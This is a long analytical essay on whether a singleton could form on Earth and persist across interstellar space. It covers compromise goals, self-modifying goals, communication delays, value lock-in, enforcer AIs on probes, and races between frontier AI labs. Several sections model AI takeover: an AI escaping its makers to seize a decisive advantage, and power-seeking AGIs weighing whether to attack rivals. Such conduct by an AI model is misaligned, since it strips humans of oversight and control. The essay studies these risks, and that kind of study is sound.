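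A singleton created by a treaty or a democracy would probably have a composite goal, one that combines the goals of several parties, because everyone whose consent it needed would want something in return. Mazeika and colleagues have already produced a small example by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, even on questions outside its training.

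If the compromise is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, it can be nearly as easy to write down as the goals it combines. But its results can be very sensitive to the weights. Suppose one party values each settled galaxy at 1, and another wants galaxies left untouched and values each settled one at −2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each settlement adds 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the total, so the civilisation settles none. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each adds 0.1, so it settles every galaxy it can reach. An outsider who knew both parties' goals exactly, but was slightly wrong about their relative influence, could be wrong about the most important prediction, whether the civilisation expands.

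Real agreements also contain vetoes, exemptions and promises to leave certain places alone, which a weighted sum may not capture. An elected government's goals change, but a compromise set out in a treaty that no party can amend alone might last for billions of years.

### Would the civilisation gamble?

The shape of a goal's utility function can matter as much as the goal's content. Suppose two civilisations, A and B, are contesting 100 units of resources. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting uses up no resources. If both have linear utility, A expects 60 from war and B expects 40, so the only division at least as good as war for both is 60 to 40.

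Now suppose each side's utility is the square root of its resources. War gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6, equivalent to a certain 36 units, and gives B 0.4 × √100 = 4, equivalent to a certain 16 units. Any share for A from 36 to 84 is therefore at least as good as war for both. Because both sides dislike risk, they have plenty of room for a deal even though a war would destroy nothing.

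| A's utility | B's utility | Shares for A that are at least as good as war for both |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 60 |
| Square root | Square root | 36 to 84 |
| Linear | Square root | 60 to 84 |
| Square root | Linear | 36 to 60 |

Disliking risk makes peace easier but weakens a civilisation's bargaining position. If A and B always settled in the middle of the range, A would get 72 if only A had linear utility, and 48 if only B did. A single-minded maximiser may therefore do well against a neighbour with more moderate tastes.

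The effect shrinks when the stakes are small. If each side also has 900 units that aren't in dispute, A's share under square-root utility can only range from 59.4 to 60.6. A modeller who assumed linear utility would therefore make little error about a quarrel over one border system, but in a war that could destroy one of the civilisations, the assumption could determine whether they predict peace or war.

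We have little evidence about which shape is more likely. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value models placed on lives and other goods often closely followed a logarithmic curve as the quantity increased. On that curve, going from 10 to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A civilisation that valued all its resources this way would never risk losing everything, however good the odds. But the models weren't choosing how to use resources of their own, so this is a weak guide to how a singleton would treat its galaxies.

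### Goals with limits and goals tied to one place

Some goals can be fully satisfied, such as keeping ten billion people safe and comfortable for as long as possible. A civilisation with only that goal might still settle other galaxies to protect itself, much as Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips keeps checking its count, but it would have much less reason to fight over them. If A and B each needed only 30 of the 100 units, any share for A from 30 to 70 would fully satisfy both.

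A civilisation like this can be dangerous when it has less than it needs. If 29 units are worth nothing to A and 30 are worth everything, A will reject a certain 29 and fight for a 60 per cent chance of winning. A neighbour that knew the threshold could prevent the fight by giving up one more unit. A gradual goal, under which 29 units are almost as good as 30, would avoid the problem.

Other goals concern only one place. If a civilisation cares only about its home galaxy, distant matter is useful only for defence or to bring home. It might send out probes to watch for threats and leave most of what they find untouched. It would have no reason to compete for the last reachable galaxies, since they are too far away to threaten or supply it. A neighbour that wanted as much territory as possible could probably get most of the space between them in exchange for a reliable guarantee of safety.

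Even if all the settlers are exact copies, their colonies will have different aims if the goal is "make the place where I live flourish". They would share one aim if it were "make the Milky Way flourish".

### Would a simple goal survive contact?

A civilisation with a simple goal might decide to change it after meeting others. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent should change its utility function if doing so will bring better results by the standards of its current one. Such a change usually helps only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function, perhaps by inspecting its code or drawing conclusions from its behaviour. Miller and colleagues think that an agent spread across light years would have particular trouble hiding its goal, because it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate its actions between them.

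Changing its own goal could let a civilisation make credible promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose a civilisation that cares only about paperclips offers to leave a neighbour's galaxy alone if the neighbour disarms. The neighbour refuses, because once it had disarmed, the civilisation could make more paperclips by breaking its promise. If the civilisation visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is worse than losing a galaxy's worth of paperclips, the neighbour can safely accept. Both avoid a war, and the civilisation ends up with more paperclips than if it had continued to care only about paperclips.

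Changing a goal can also be a bargaining tactic. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but if both agents make themselves this stubborn, neither gets anything. If two ordinary agents would split the money equally, and each must decide whether to become stubborn without knowing what the other will do, becoming stubborn is the better choice as long as the other's chance of doing so is below 60 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each becomes stubborn with exactly that probability. They then end up with nothing 36 per cent of the time and get an average of $32 each, compared with $50 each if neither could change its goal.

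An agent could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that others could predict its refusal. But it would have to define blackmail carefully because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee without payment is also making a demand. Rules about promises, revenge and threats would all make the utility function longer, and a modeller who knew only that the civilisation had started out wanting paperclips could badly misjudge its diplomacy.

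An agent can change its goal through a series of steps, each reasonable at the time, and end up with one that is terrible by its original standard. Suppose a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and both adopt an equal mixture of the two goals. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The gain in thumbtacks may be large enough for both to agree, and the original paperclip maximiser would then want to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that was bad by its original standard, but that rule would have given its ally less reason to trust it.

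Miller and colleagues also consider many equally advanced agents competing so fiercely that a slight disadvantage is fatal. If they can't agree to limit the competition, the survivors may have given up almost everything they originally cared about in order to be better allies, bargainers and enemies. Their goals might become nearly identical. As on Hanson's frontier, an outsider could predict their behaviour from the competition without knowing what they originally wanted. Two large civilisations that share a border and can defend themselves are under much less pressure, so they would probably keep their original goals and add a few terms.

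By the same reasoning, an agent that quickly became the most powerful in its surroundings would probably keep its original goal, because it wouldn't need to care how others treated it. A stable goal is therefore most plausible for a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, which has no rivals within reach, and less plausible in models where two civilisations meet. However, Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI that took over the solar system might consider how its treatment of life on Earth would look to other powers it expected to meet.

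## Could a singleton hold together across interstellar distances?

A singleton that never changed its goal would still have to pursue it in places that it couldn't contact quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, so delays grow with the size of the territory:

| Route | Time for a message | Time for a question and an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes |
| Earth to Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours |
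| Earth to the star Gliese 581 | 20 years | 41 years |
| Edge to edge of the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 200,000 years |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay about governing distant settlements, cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. In three months, light passes every planet in the solar system but covers only about a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest star.

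Longer lives might raise this limit. Beings who lived a hundred times as long as the Victorians might tolerate delays of 25 years. But faster thinking would lower it. For a digital mind running a thousand times as fast as a human one, three months would pass in a little over two hours, which is enough time for a signal from the Sun to pass Saturn but not to reach Uranus.

The expansion of space will end contact between distant regions. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, but the gaps between such groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A signal has to cross the new space that appears ahead of it as well as the original gap. If the gap is wider than about 17 billion light-years when the signal leaves, the signal will never arrive. Two groups that are now 10 million light-years apart will reach that point in about 130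 billion years, after nearly 11 doublings. During the last 12 billion years before then, each group could still send messages to the other but could never receive a reply.

### One mind becomes many copies

Signals cross a human brain in a few hundredths of a second. In a mind that filled the Milky Way, a thought that drew on both edges would take at least 100,000 years. A superintelligence working at every star would therefore need a separate copy of itself at each one. Hanson expects even very strange future minds to be more coherent locally than over long distances, because local communication takes fewer resources. He thinks tensions between local and distant plans would lead to something like conflicts, promises and deals.

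Identical copies can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies, 20 light-years apart, both see an unclaimed star halfway between them. If both send a probe, one probe is wasted, and if each leaves the star to the other, nobody settles it. If each tosses a coin to decide, there is only a 50% chance that exactly one will send a probe. A rule set before they separated, such as "the older colony goes first", solves the problem, but only in situations that someone foresaw.

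Copies also learn different things. If one detects an alien fleet, another copy 500 light-years away may keep sending settlers into the fleet's path for 500 years. The first copy can predict this because it knows how the other thinks and when the news will arrive, but its predictions will get worse as their experiences diverge.

### Why settlers might break away

Hanson's 2008 chapter explains that a central government would lose control of its settlers once growth and innovation both slow in the region around Earth. Until then, the centre can send a later, richer and more advanced expedition to overrun any colonists who break its rules. After the slowdown, a later expedition no longer has much advantage over them.

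If rebels leave at half the speed of light, a force sent from the centre a century later can catch them in flight only if it has faster engines. With new engines that reach 80 per cent of the speed of light, it would catch them 167 years after setting out. If the rebels travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, even a pursuer moving at almost exactly light speed would need nearly 10,000 years to catch them.

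The rebels have to stop somewhere, but they may have built defences and launched colonies of their own by the time the pursuers arrive. If the number of rebel colonies doubles every thousand years, there will be about a thousand after 10,000 years, and the centre will have to deal with each one. Rewards from the centre also stop working, because a colony that waits for a reward falls behind those that don't.

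Fugitives might not need to be powerful. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider what happens when a powerful group in space tries to constrain a weaker one. They think competing groups would most likely flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions and claim as many resources as possible. Both would be fairly easy for any reasonably large group whose machines can turn new resources into more manufacturing capacity.

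However, Armstrong and colleagues argue that mass expansion can also prevent escape. If a singleton sent probes to every reachable galaxy before anyone rebelled, fugitives would find an outpost wherever they went. They conclude that the shape of human society in space may depend on who expands first. A singleton could therefore prevent escape by launching early enough, but it would then need all its outposts to stay loyal.

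Hanson's argument also depends on some settlers wanting to disobey. Under the million-year central government he imagines, every colonist works to stop their neighbours, descendants and future selves from deviating, so it would matter much less that the centre couldn't punish anyone.

### Would a divided cosmos be at war?

Some writers think settlers without a common government would end up fighting. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make humanity less safe, partly because colonies could redirect asteroids as weapons. The philosopher Torres, who drew on Deudney's work before the book came out, applied a similar argument to settlements around other stars in a 2018 article for the science magazine *Nautilus*.

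Torres expects evolution and technology to turn the settlers into many species with different ideologies. They would have trouble understanding one another, and some might doubt that others were conscious. Each would arm itself in case its neighbours attacked, the neighbours would see this as a threat and do the same, and war could follow even if everyone wanted peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

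Governments on Earth help people escape this dilemma by enforcing laws. Torres argues that no government could respond quickly enough across interstellar space, just as a police force that took three weeks to answer a call would be of little use. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because a victim might not know which of billions of species to retaliate against.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher reconstructs the argument and finds that at most it shows settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. He suspects that distance would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. He also asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

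In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, Ćirković (2018) regards delays within the solar system as trivial. He compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. This is more optimistic than Kohler's three months. He accepts that delays of millennia or more would have at least some of the effects Torres describes.

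Ćirković also argues that attackers would gain little. Even if settlers claimed 99 per cent of the stars in the galaxy, more than a billion would remain undefended, so attackers could get resources more easily than by invading. People who wanted to spread an ideology could do it by radio. As for weapons that could destroy a galaxy, he calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy equivalent of the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and at least tens of millions of years.

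He is less convincing when he argues that minds no longer shaped by biological evolution would lose their aggression. A paperclip maximiser has no inherited instinct for territory, but it could still attack a neighbour for its matter. The security dilemma also depends mainly on whether anyone can do serious damage from far away, which we don't yet know, and not on greed or instinct.

Danaher and Ćirković give good reasons to think many scattered civilisations could live in peace. But neither shows that a central government could hold them together, and Ćirković mostly argues that they wouldn't need one. To hold together, a singleton would have to rely on something other than orders and expeditions from home.

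### Keeping a goal for a billion years

A singleton might hold together if every settlement permanently had the same values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that this will become technically feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. They think AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and that institutions built from such systems could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

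Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors with different values take over. An AI system can keep working indefinitely, and its operators can restart it from a stored copy if its values begin to shift. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution can defend itself, for example because the leading economic and military powers set it up together. They describe what is possible and mostly don't argue that it is likely or desirable.

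Stored copies can decay too. A worked example in the online discussion of *AGI and lock-in* shows how redundancy can prevent this. Suppose that each stored bit has a chance of flipping of

p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

per day, a figure based on failures in ordinary computer memory. Over a billion years, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, the chance that a single unprotected bit never flips is

e^(−5.5) ≈ 0.004,

so nearly all the information is lost.

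If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, a bit is lost only if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3p². Over a billion years, this would produce about 2 million errors in a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). With five copies, three must flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10p³. The petabyte then has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the billion years without an error.

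A galactic singleton might need one such file at each of 100 billion stars. The same method gives the expected number of errors after a billion years:

| Copies of each bit | Errors in one petabyte | Errors in all 100 billion files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 10 million |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |

Going from five copies to seven is enough to make even one error anywhere in the galaxy unlikely.

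An accident could destroy a whole computer, so the online example adds backups at five separate sites. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces a failed site within a day, there is about a 99.96 per cent chance that the five will never all fail together in a billion years. With five copies of each bit at each site, there are 25 copies in total. Storing that many copies of all its data would be a heavy burden for a civilisation, but storing them for only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would not.

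These calculations assume that failures are independent. A design fault shared by all the computers, or a war that reached all five sites, could corrupt or destroy every copy, however many there were. The civilisation also has to keep the power on and replace worn-out hardware.

### Errors that copying can't fix

A civilisation can preserve its goal perfectly and still misunderstand it. One objection in the same discussion uses the example of a civilisation that wants as much pleasure as possible, so it fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure efficiently. One of its AIs finds a persuasive argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. But the argument relies on a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Error-correcting codes can't detect this mistake because the stored goal hasn't changed.

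This could also divide a scattered singleton. Two colonies with identical files might come across different arguments, or the same ones in a different order, and reach opposite conclusions about what their goal requires, so that each thinks the other is mistaken.

A singleton could forbid any reasoning that might change how it interprets its goal, but this could be very wasteful. It might lock in a poor design for hedonium, and it would have trouble developing technologies whose safe use raises philosophical questions. A less drastic precaution is to repeat important reasoning under different conditions and have many minds review it. Each colony could do this by itself, though the review would miss any flaw that all the reviewers shared.

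Colonies could also check on one another by exchanging short mathematical fingerprints of their files. The fingerprint of a petabyte file takes only a few hundred bits to send, and changing the file would change the fingerprint. But a colony that had deliberately changed its goal could keep sending the old fingerprint, so the check would work only if something local that the colony couldn't corrupt inspected the file.

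### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's essay proposes such a local enforcer, a superintelligent "nightwatchman" aboard every probe that leaves the solar system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The proposal develops an idea from *AI 2040*, a plan by the research nonprofit AI Futures Project that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

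The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, meaning a lead large enough to take control. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or launching any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves however they liked. The nightwatchman would already be there when a crime began, which answers Torres's objection about slow enforcement.

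Nightwatchmen could also prevent cheating in long-distance trade. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make hedonium, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and immediately make him keep his promise.

The enforcers would have to be extremely reliable. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that if many independent settlements can each start a disaster that destroys the galaxy, one eventually will. Suppose each of a billion settled systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting one. The chance that at least one does is 0.1 per cent per century and 63 per cent over 100,000 years. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent for a billion years, each system's chance would have to be below one in a billion billion per century.

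Such disasters may be physically impossible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If no weapon can destroy more than its own neighbourhood, a singleton could survive some failures.

Forethought also describes a trade-off between using one nightwatchman design and using many. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal bug. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. With ten independent designs, the colonies almost certainly won't all fail, but there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one design is faulty, which is worse if a single rogue colony could destroy everything. Putting three designs on every probe and following the majority would reduce each colony's risk to about 0.03 per cent, but only if the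 bugs were independent and one faulty nightwatchman couldn't overpower the other two.

Timing may be the hardest part, because a nightwatchman sent after colonists had left might fail to catch them or might arrive too weak to take control. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, doubts that meaningful rules for settling space will be in place in time, given how little progress governments have made in recent decades. A singleton that already controlled the solar system could refuse to let any probe leave without an enforcer.

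Updating the rules would also be slow. If everyone in the Milky Way voted on a new law, votes from the edge would take about 50,000 years to reach the middle, and the result would take another 50,000 to come back. Once the expansion of space cut regions off from one another, no update could pass between them. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, because a disaster in one region could no longer spread to the rest, though this would not prevent suffering within a region.

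### Threats that no singleton could prevent

Even a perfectly loyal singleton might not last forever. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its existence, but the blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects that perhaps nothing could. The universe might run out of usable energy, collapse, or expand so fast that it tears everything apart. Vacuum decay might also begin naturally, and because it would spread at the speed of light, nobody could detect it before it arrived.

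Taken literally, Bostrom's wording might therefore make singletons impossible, so it is more useful to read it as a claim about threats that some possible agent could prevent. A government that can defeat every rebel and invader is still supreme, even though it can't stop the stars from burning out.

If distant regions separated, the singleton would lose control of them, but nothing would be destroyed. Each region could continue as its own singleton, and those that still had the original goal would keep pursuing it, so a modeller might notice little change in their behaviour.

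### What kind of unity do the models need?

There may be no sharp line between one agent and many. The parts of a human mind don't communicate or coordinate perfectly, while people in different countries coordinate well enough to run airlines and stock exchanges. We could measure a civilisation's unity by how much it loses to conflict between its parts. In the earlier contest between two powers for a galaxy, each burned half its holdings. If better coordination cut that share to a thousandth, we could treat the two as one agent and estimate their total wealth with little error, even if they still disagreed about nearly everything.

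The models need different kinds of unity. Models of expanding aliens need neither shared goals nor common command. The plan to launch probes at every reachable galaxy needs common command, but only at the start, when everyone involved is still in or near one solar system. For a civilisation to stay hidden or lie dormant for a trillion years, every settlement must follow the same rule. Local enforcers could ensure this even if the inhabitants had different goals and had not heard from home for a million years.

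Bargaining with aliens is harder, because a border settlement may have to decide for its whole civilisation without consulting the others. Suppose the aliens offer to leave the settlement alone if it lets them pass and take a hundred unclaimed galaxies that the rest of its civilisation plans to settle. A settlement that cares only about itself will accept. If all the settlements want the same outcome for the universe as a whole, the one at the border can negotiate on behalf of the others, since it would lose as much as they would from a bad deal.

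A merger between two civilisations would also need common command, because every settlement would have to hand over its property. In a civilisation 10 million light-years across, an order from one edge would take 10 million years to reach the other, and the settlements there would have to recognise it as genuine and still be willing to obey. Giving every probe instructions before launch about when to accept a merger would be easier, but the civilisation would then have to decide its terms before knowing whom it would meet.

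## How likely is it that Earth-originating life will form a singleton?

If a singleton forms, it will probably do so on or near the Earth, although distance could break it up once it has spread between the stars. One power might get far enough ahead of the others to take control. Alternatively, the world's powers might agree to unite, or cooperate so closely that they end up with a single agency at the top. These routes can overlap, because a power with a large lead could dictate the terms of a union.

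### A lead large enough to take control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Its holder could be a government, a company or an AI that had escaped its makers' control. To form a singleton, the holder would also have to use the advantage. The United States, the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, may or may not have been strong enough to take over the world, but it didn't try.

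A lead of a few months wouldn't threaten anyone in most industries. The argument that it could become decisive in AI starts from the idea that AI will do AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Suppose two powers follow the same path of growth, one of them six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose instead that the leader's first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After t months, the leader's capability is

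24/(24 − t)

and the follower's is

24/(30 − t).

| Months since the start | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.6 | 9 times |

The follower is six months behind throughout, but the leader's advantage keeps growing. If the leader faced three equal followers, it would match all three combined from month 21.

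The formula goes to infinity at month 24, so something must slow the growth before then. If both powers stop growing at 32, the follower catches up in month 29. The leader is at least three times as capable as the follower for a little under seven months, and would have to take control in that time.

Growth might also never become this fast. If developers need three months to train each new model, a six-month lead allows only two rounds of improvement, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. A small lead can become overwhelming only if capability doubles in a time much shorter than the lead.

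### Do innovations leak?

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself could become superintelligent within weeks or even hours, leaving everyone else far behind. Hanson thought progress would come from many small innovations in many places, and that these would spread. Rivals copy products, hire away staff and buy what they can't make, so a whole economy tends to grow together.

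One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team make even better ones. They did, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the brains of the people using them, which were the most important part of the process of improvement. He argued that an AI could improve that part too.

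Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry both greatly accelerated economic growth without letting one group take over the world. Assadi estimates in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. This made Britain a leading power, but its rivals industrialised too.

In the example of the two powers, if leaks through spying and staff moves cut the follower's delay from six months to one, the leader's advantage in the last row of the table falls from nine times to 2.3 times. Hanson's argument therefore requires only that followers learn the main ideas fairly quickly, not that they copy the leader perfectly.

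Progress so far looks more like Hanson's picture, since several companies have built similar AI systems at similar times. But Yudkowsky's argument is about the period after AI can do nearly all the research. A leader that relied on AI researchers would have fewer human staff for its rivals to hire, and it could keep its best models to itself.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might gain a decisive lead through economic growth, without a secret breakthrough. Assadi suggests that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution could take a country from 15 per cent of world output, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 per cent. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, this would take about seven years. But if other countries adopted its technology after two years and then grew just as fast, its share would level off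 at about 40 per cent.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone, because accelerating growth can widen a lead. If one economy is 20 per cent larger than another, and each economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, the larger will have grown tenfold by the time the smaller has quadrupled, making it three times as big. This can happen even if both use the same technology. The effect would be much weaker if the two traded freely and shared their discoveries, because growth would then depend mostly on their combined size.

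Economic dominance may not be enough for control. Assadi points out that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output could still have a lot of leverage over one with 95 per cent. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the political influence. Conversely, if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without a large economic lead.

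### A race between attack and defence

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AGI to seek power would disable all the others. Their basic model has two such AGIs and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (T) runs from when an AGI first exists to when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* (L) is how long after the first AGI the second one starts its takeoff.
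- *Attack time* (A) is how long the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (D) is how long the second needs to make itself safe.

The first AGI can strike at time T + A, and the second is safe from time L + T + D. The first therefore wins if

A < L + D.

If the second AGI is 30 days behind and needs 10 days to defend itself, the first wins as long as it can attack in less than 40 days; otherwise both survive.

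Takeoff time cancels out, so the speed of takeoff makes no difference by itself. Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In one of his examples, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. It reaches superintelligence three months before the next project's AI starts driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different result because they assume a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker has become. If stronger attackers could break through weaker defences, a growing advantage like the one in the table would matter again.

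They also show how to turn the model into probabilities. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, with defence about twice as quick as attack. This person puts a 92 per cent probability on the lag or the defence time being longer than the attack time. Either is enough for the first AGI to win, so its chance of winning is at least 92 per cent. If the lag instead averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with only a little uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but the answer depends almost entirely on the estimates we put in.

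Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. With more effort, the defender might find and repair nearly all the flaws, so cheap and thorough AI security testing could give defenders the advantage.

### Would the leader attack?

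An AGI that could win might still hold back. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If victory is also worth only 70, because the AGI is nearly satisfied with what it already has, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent. A resource-linear agent is therefore more likely to try to become a singleton than one with limited wants.

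More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat each rival before that rival is safe from attack. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all is only 33 per cent. An AGI that isn't sure whether it is in the lead also has a stronger reason to defend itself, since a rival may be about to attack.

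Weaker powers can also join forces. Suppose the strongest has 40 per cent of all military power and three others have 20 per cent each. It could defeat any of them alone, but not all three together, so they have a reason to defend one another. Such coalitions helped prevent any one state from ruling Europe. A coalition would fail if the leader grew too quickly or could disable its rivals before they noticed. A coalition that stayed united after defeating the leader might itself become a singleton.

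Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AGIs can't bargain, which leaves out mergers that might let them avoid a fight. They argue that the weaker side would gain little from concessions, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. Their model covers only conflict between AGIs. The winner would also have to overcome governments and armies to control the world, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that such a conflict would look more like a conventional war.

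### How large are the leads in late 2026?

The leading AI companies have similarly capable models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale for comparing models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

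Which model leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which may matter more for automating AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark designed around the work where frontier AI is most valuable, but found it weak at software engineering.

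Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match the proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, the delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. On this measure, no company's released models are more than about three months ahead of everyone else's. But in cybersecurity, which matters a lot in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

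If the nearest rival is only weeks behind, a company or its AI would have to take control within weeks, or grow so fast that a few weeks made a large difference. This makes a runaway lead less likely at the current pace, but less so if AI research speeds up sharply, because a lag of a few weeks could then separate systems with very different abilities. Some evidence suggests that people are still needed for a lot of research work. Hong gave six models, including the top two, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. But these were one organisation's tasks, and a model could fail them and still greatly accelerate AI research.

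Comparisons of released models can also miss large differences in power between laboratories. One laboratory may have a much better model that it hasn't released. Another may have a model as good as its rival's but only a tenth of the computer chips, so it can run only a tenth as many copies.

A leading power that failed to conquer its rivals would still control nearly all of the future civilisation's resources if it could stop them from launching probes until its own had claimed the reachable galaxies. It wouldn't be a singleton while its rivals on Earth remained independent, but a model that treated the civilisation as one agent might still predict its settlement of space quite well.

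### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom's main evidence that a singleton will form is that people have organised themselves on larger and larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states and modern nations. Assadi notes a similar pattern in the history of life, from single cells to multicellular animals and then to animals that live in groups.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Wendt (2003) cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. If the rate of decline was steady, the number halved about every 260 years. Going from 200 to one would take nearly eight more halvings, or about 2,000 years. In a 2015 talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt dated the 600,000 communities to 5,000 years ago, which would raise the remaining time to about 3,300 years.

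This calculation is rough because the number of states matters less than whether any of them could resist the rest. Decolonisation created many new states in the twentieth century, but most of them were too weak to block a world government. But the trend might stop at two or three large powers that kept one another in check. As Assadi points out, no state has ever ruled the whole world. A trend towards fewer units gives some reason to expect more mergers, though the last merger would differ from earlier ones because there would be no outside enemy to unite against.

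### Wendt's case for a world state

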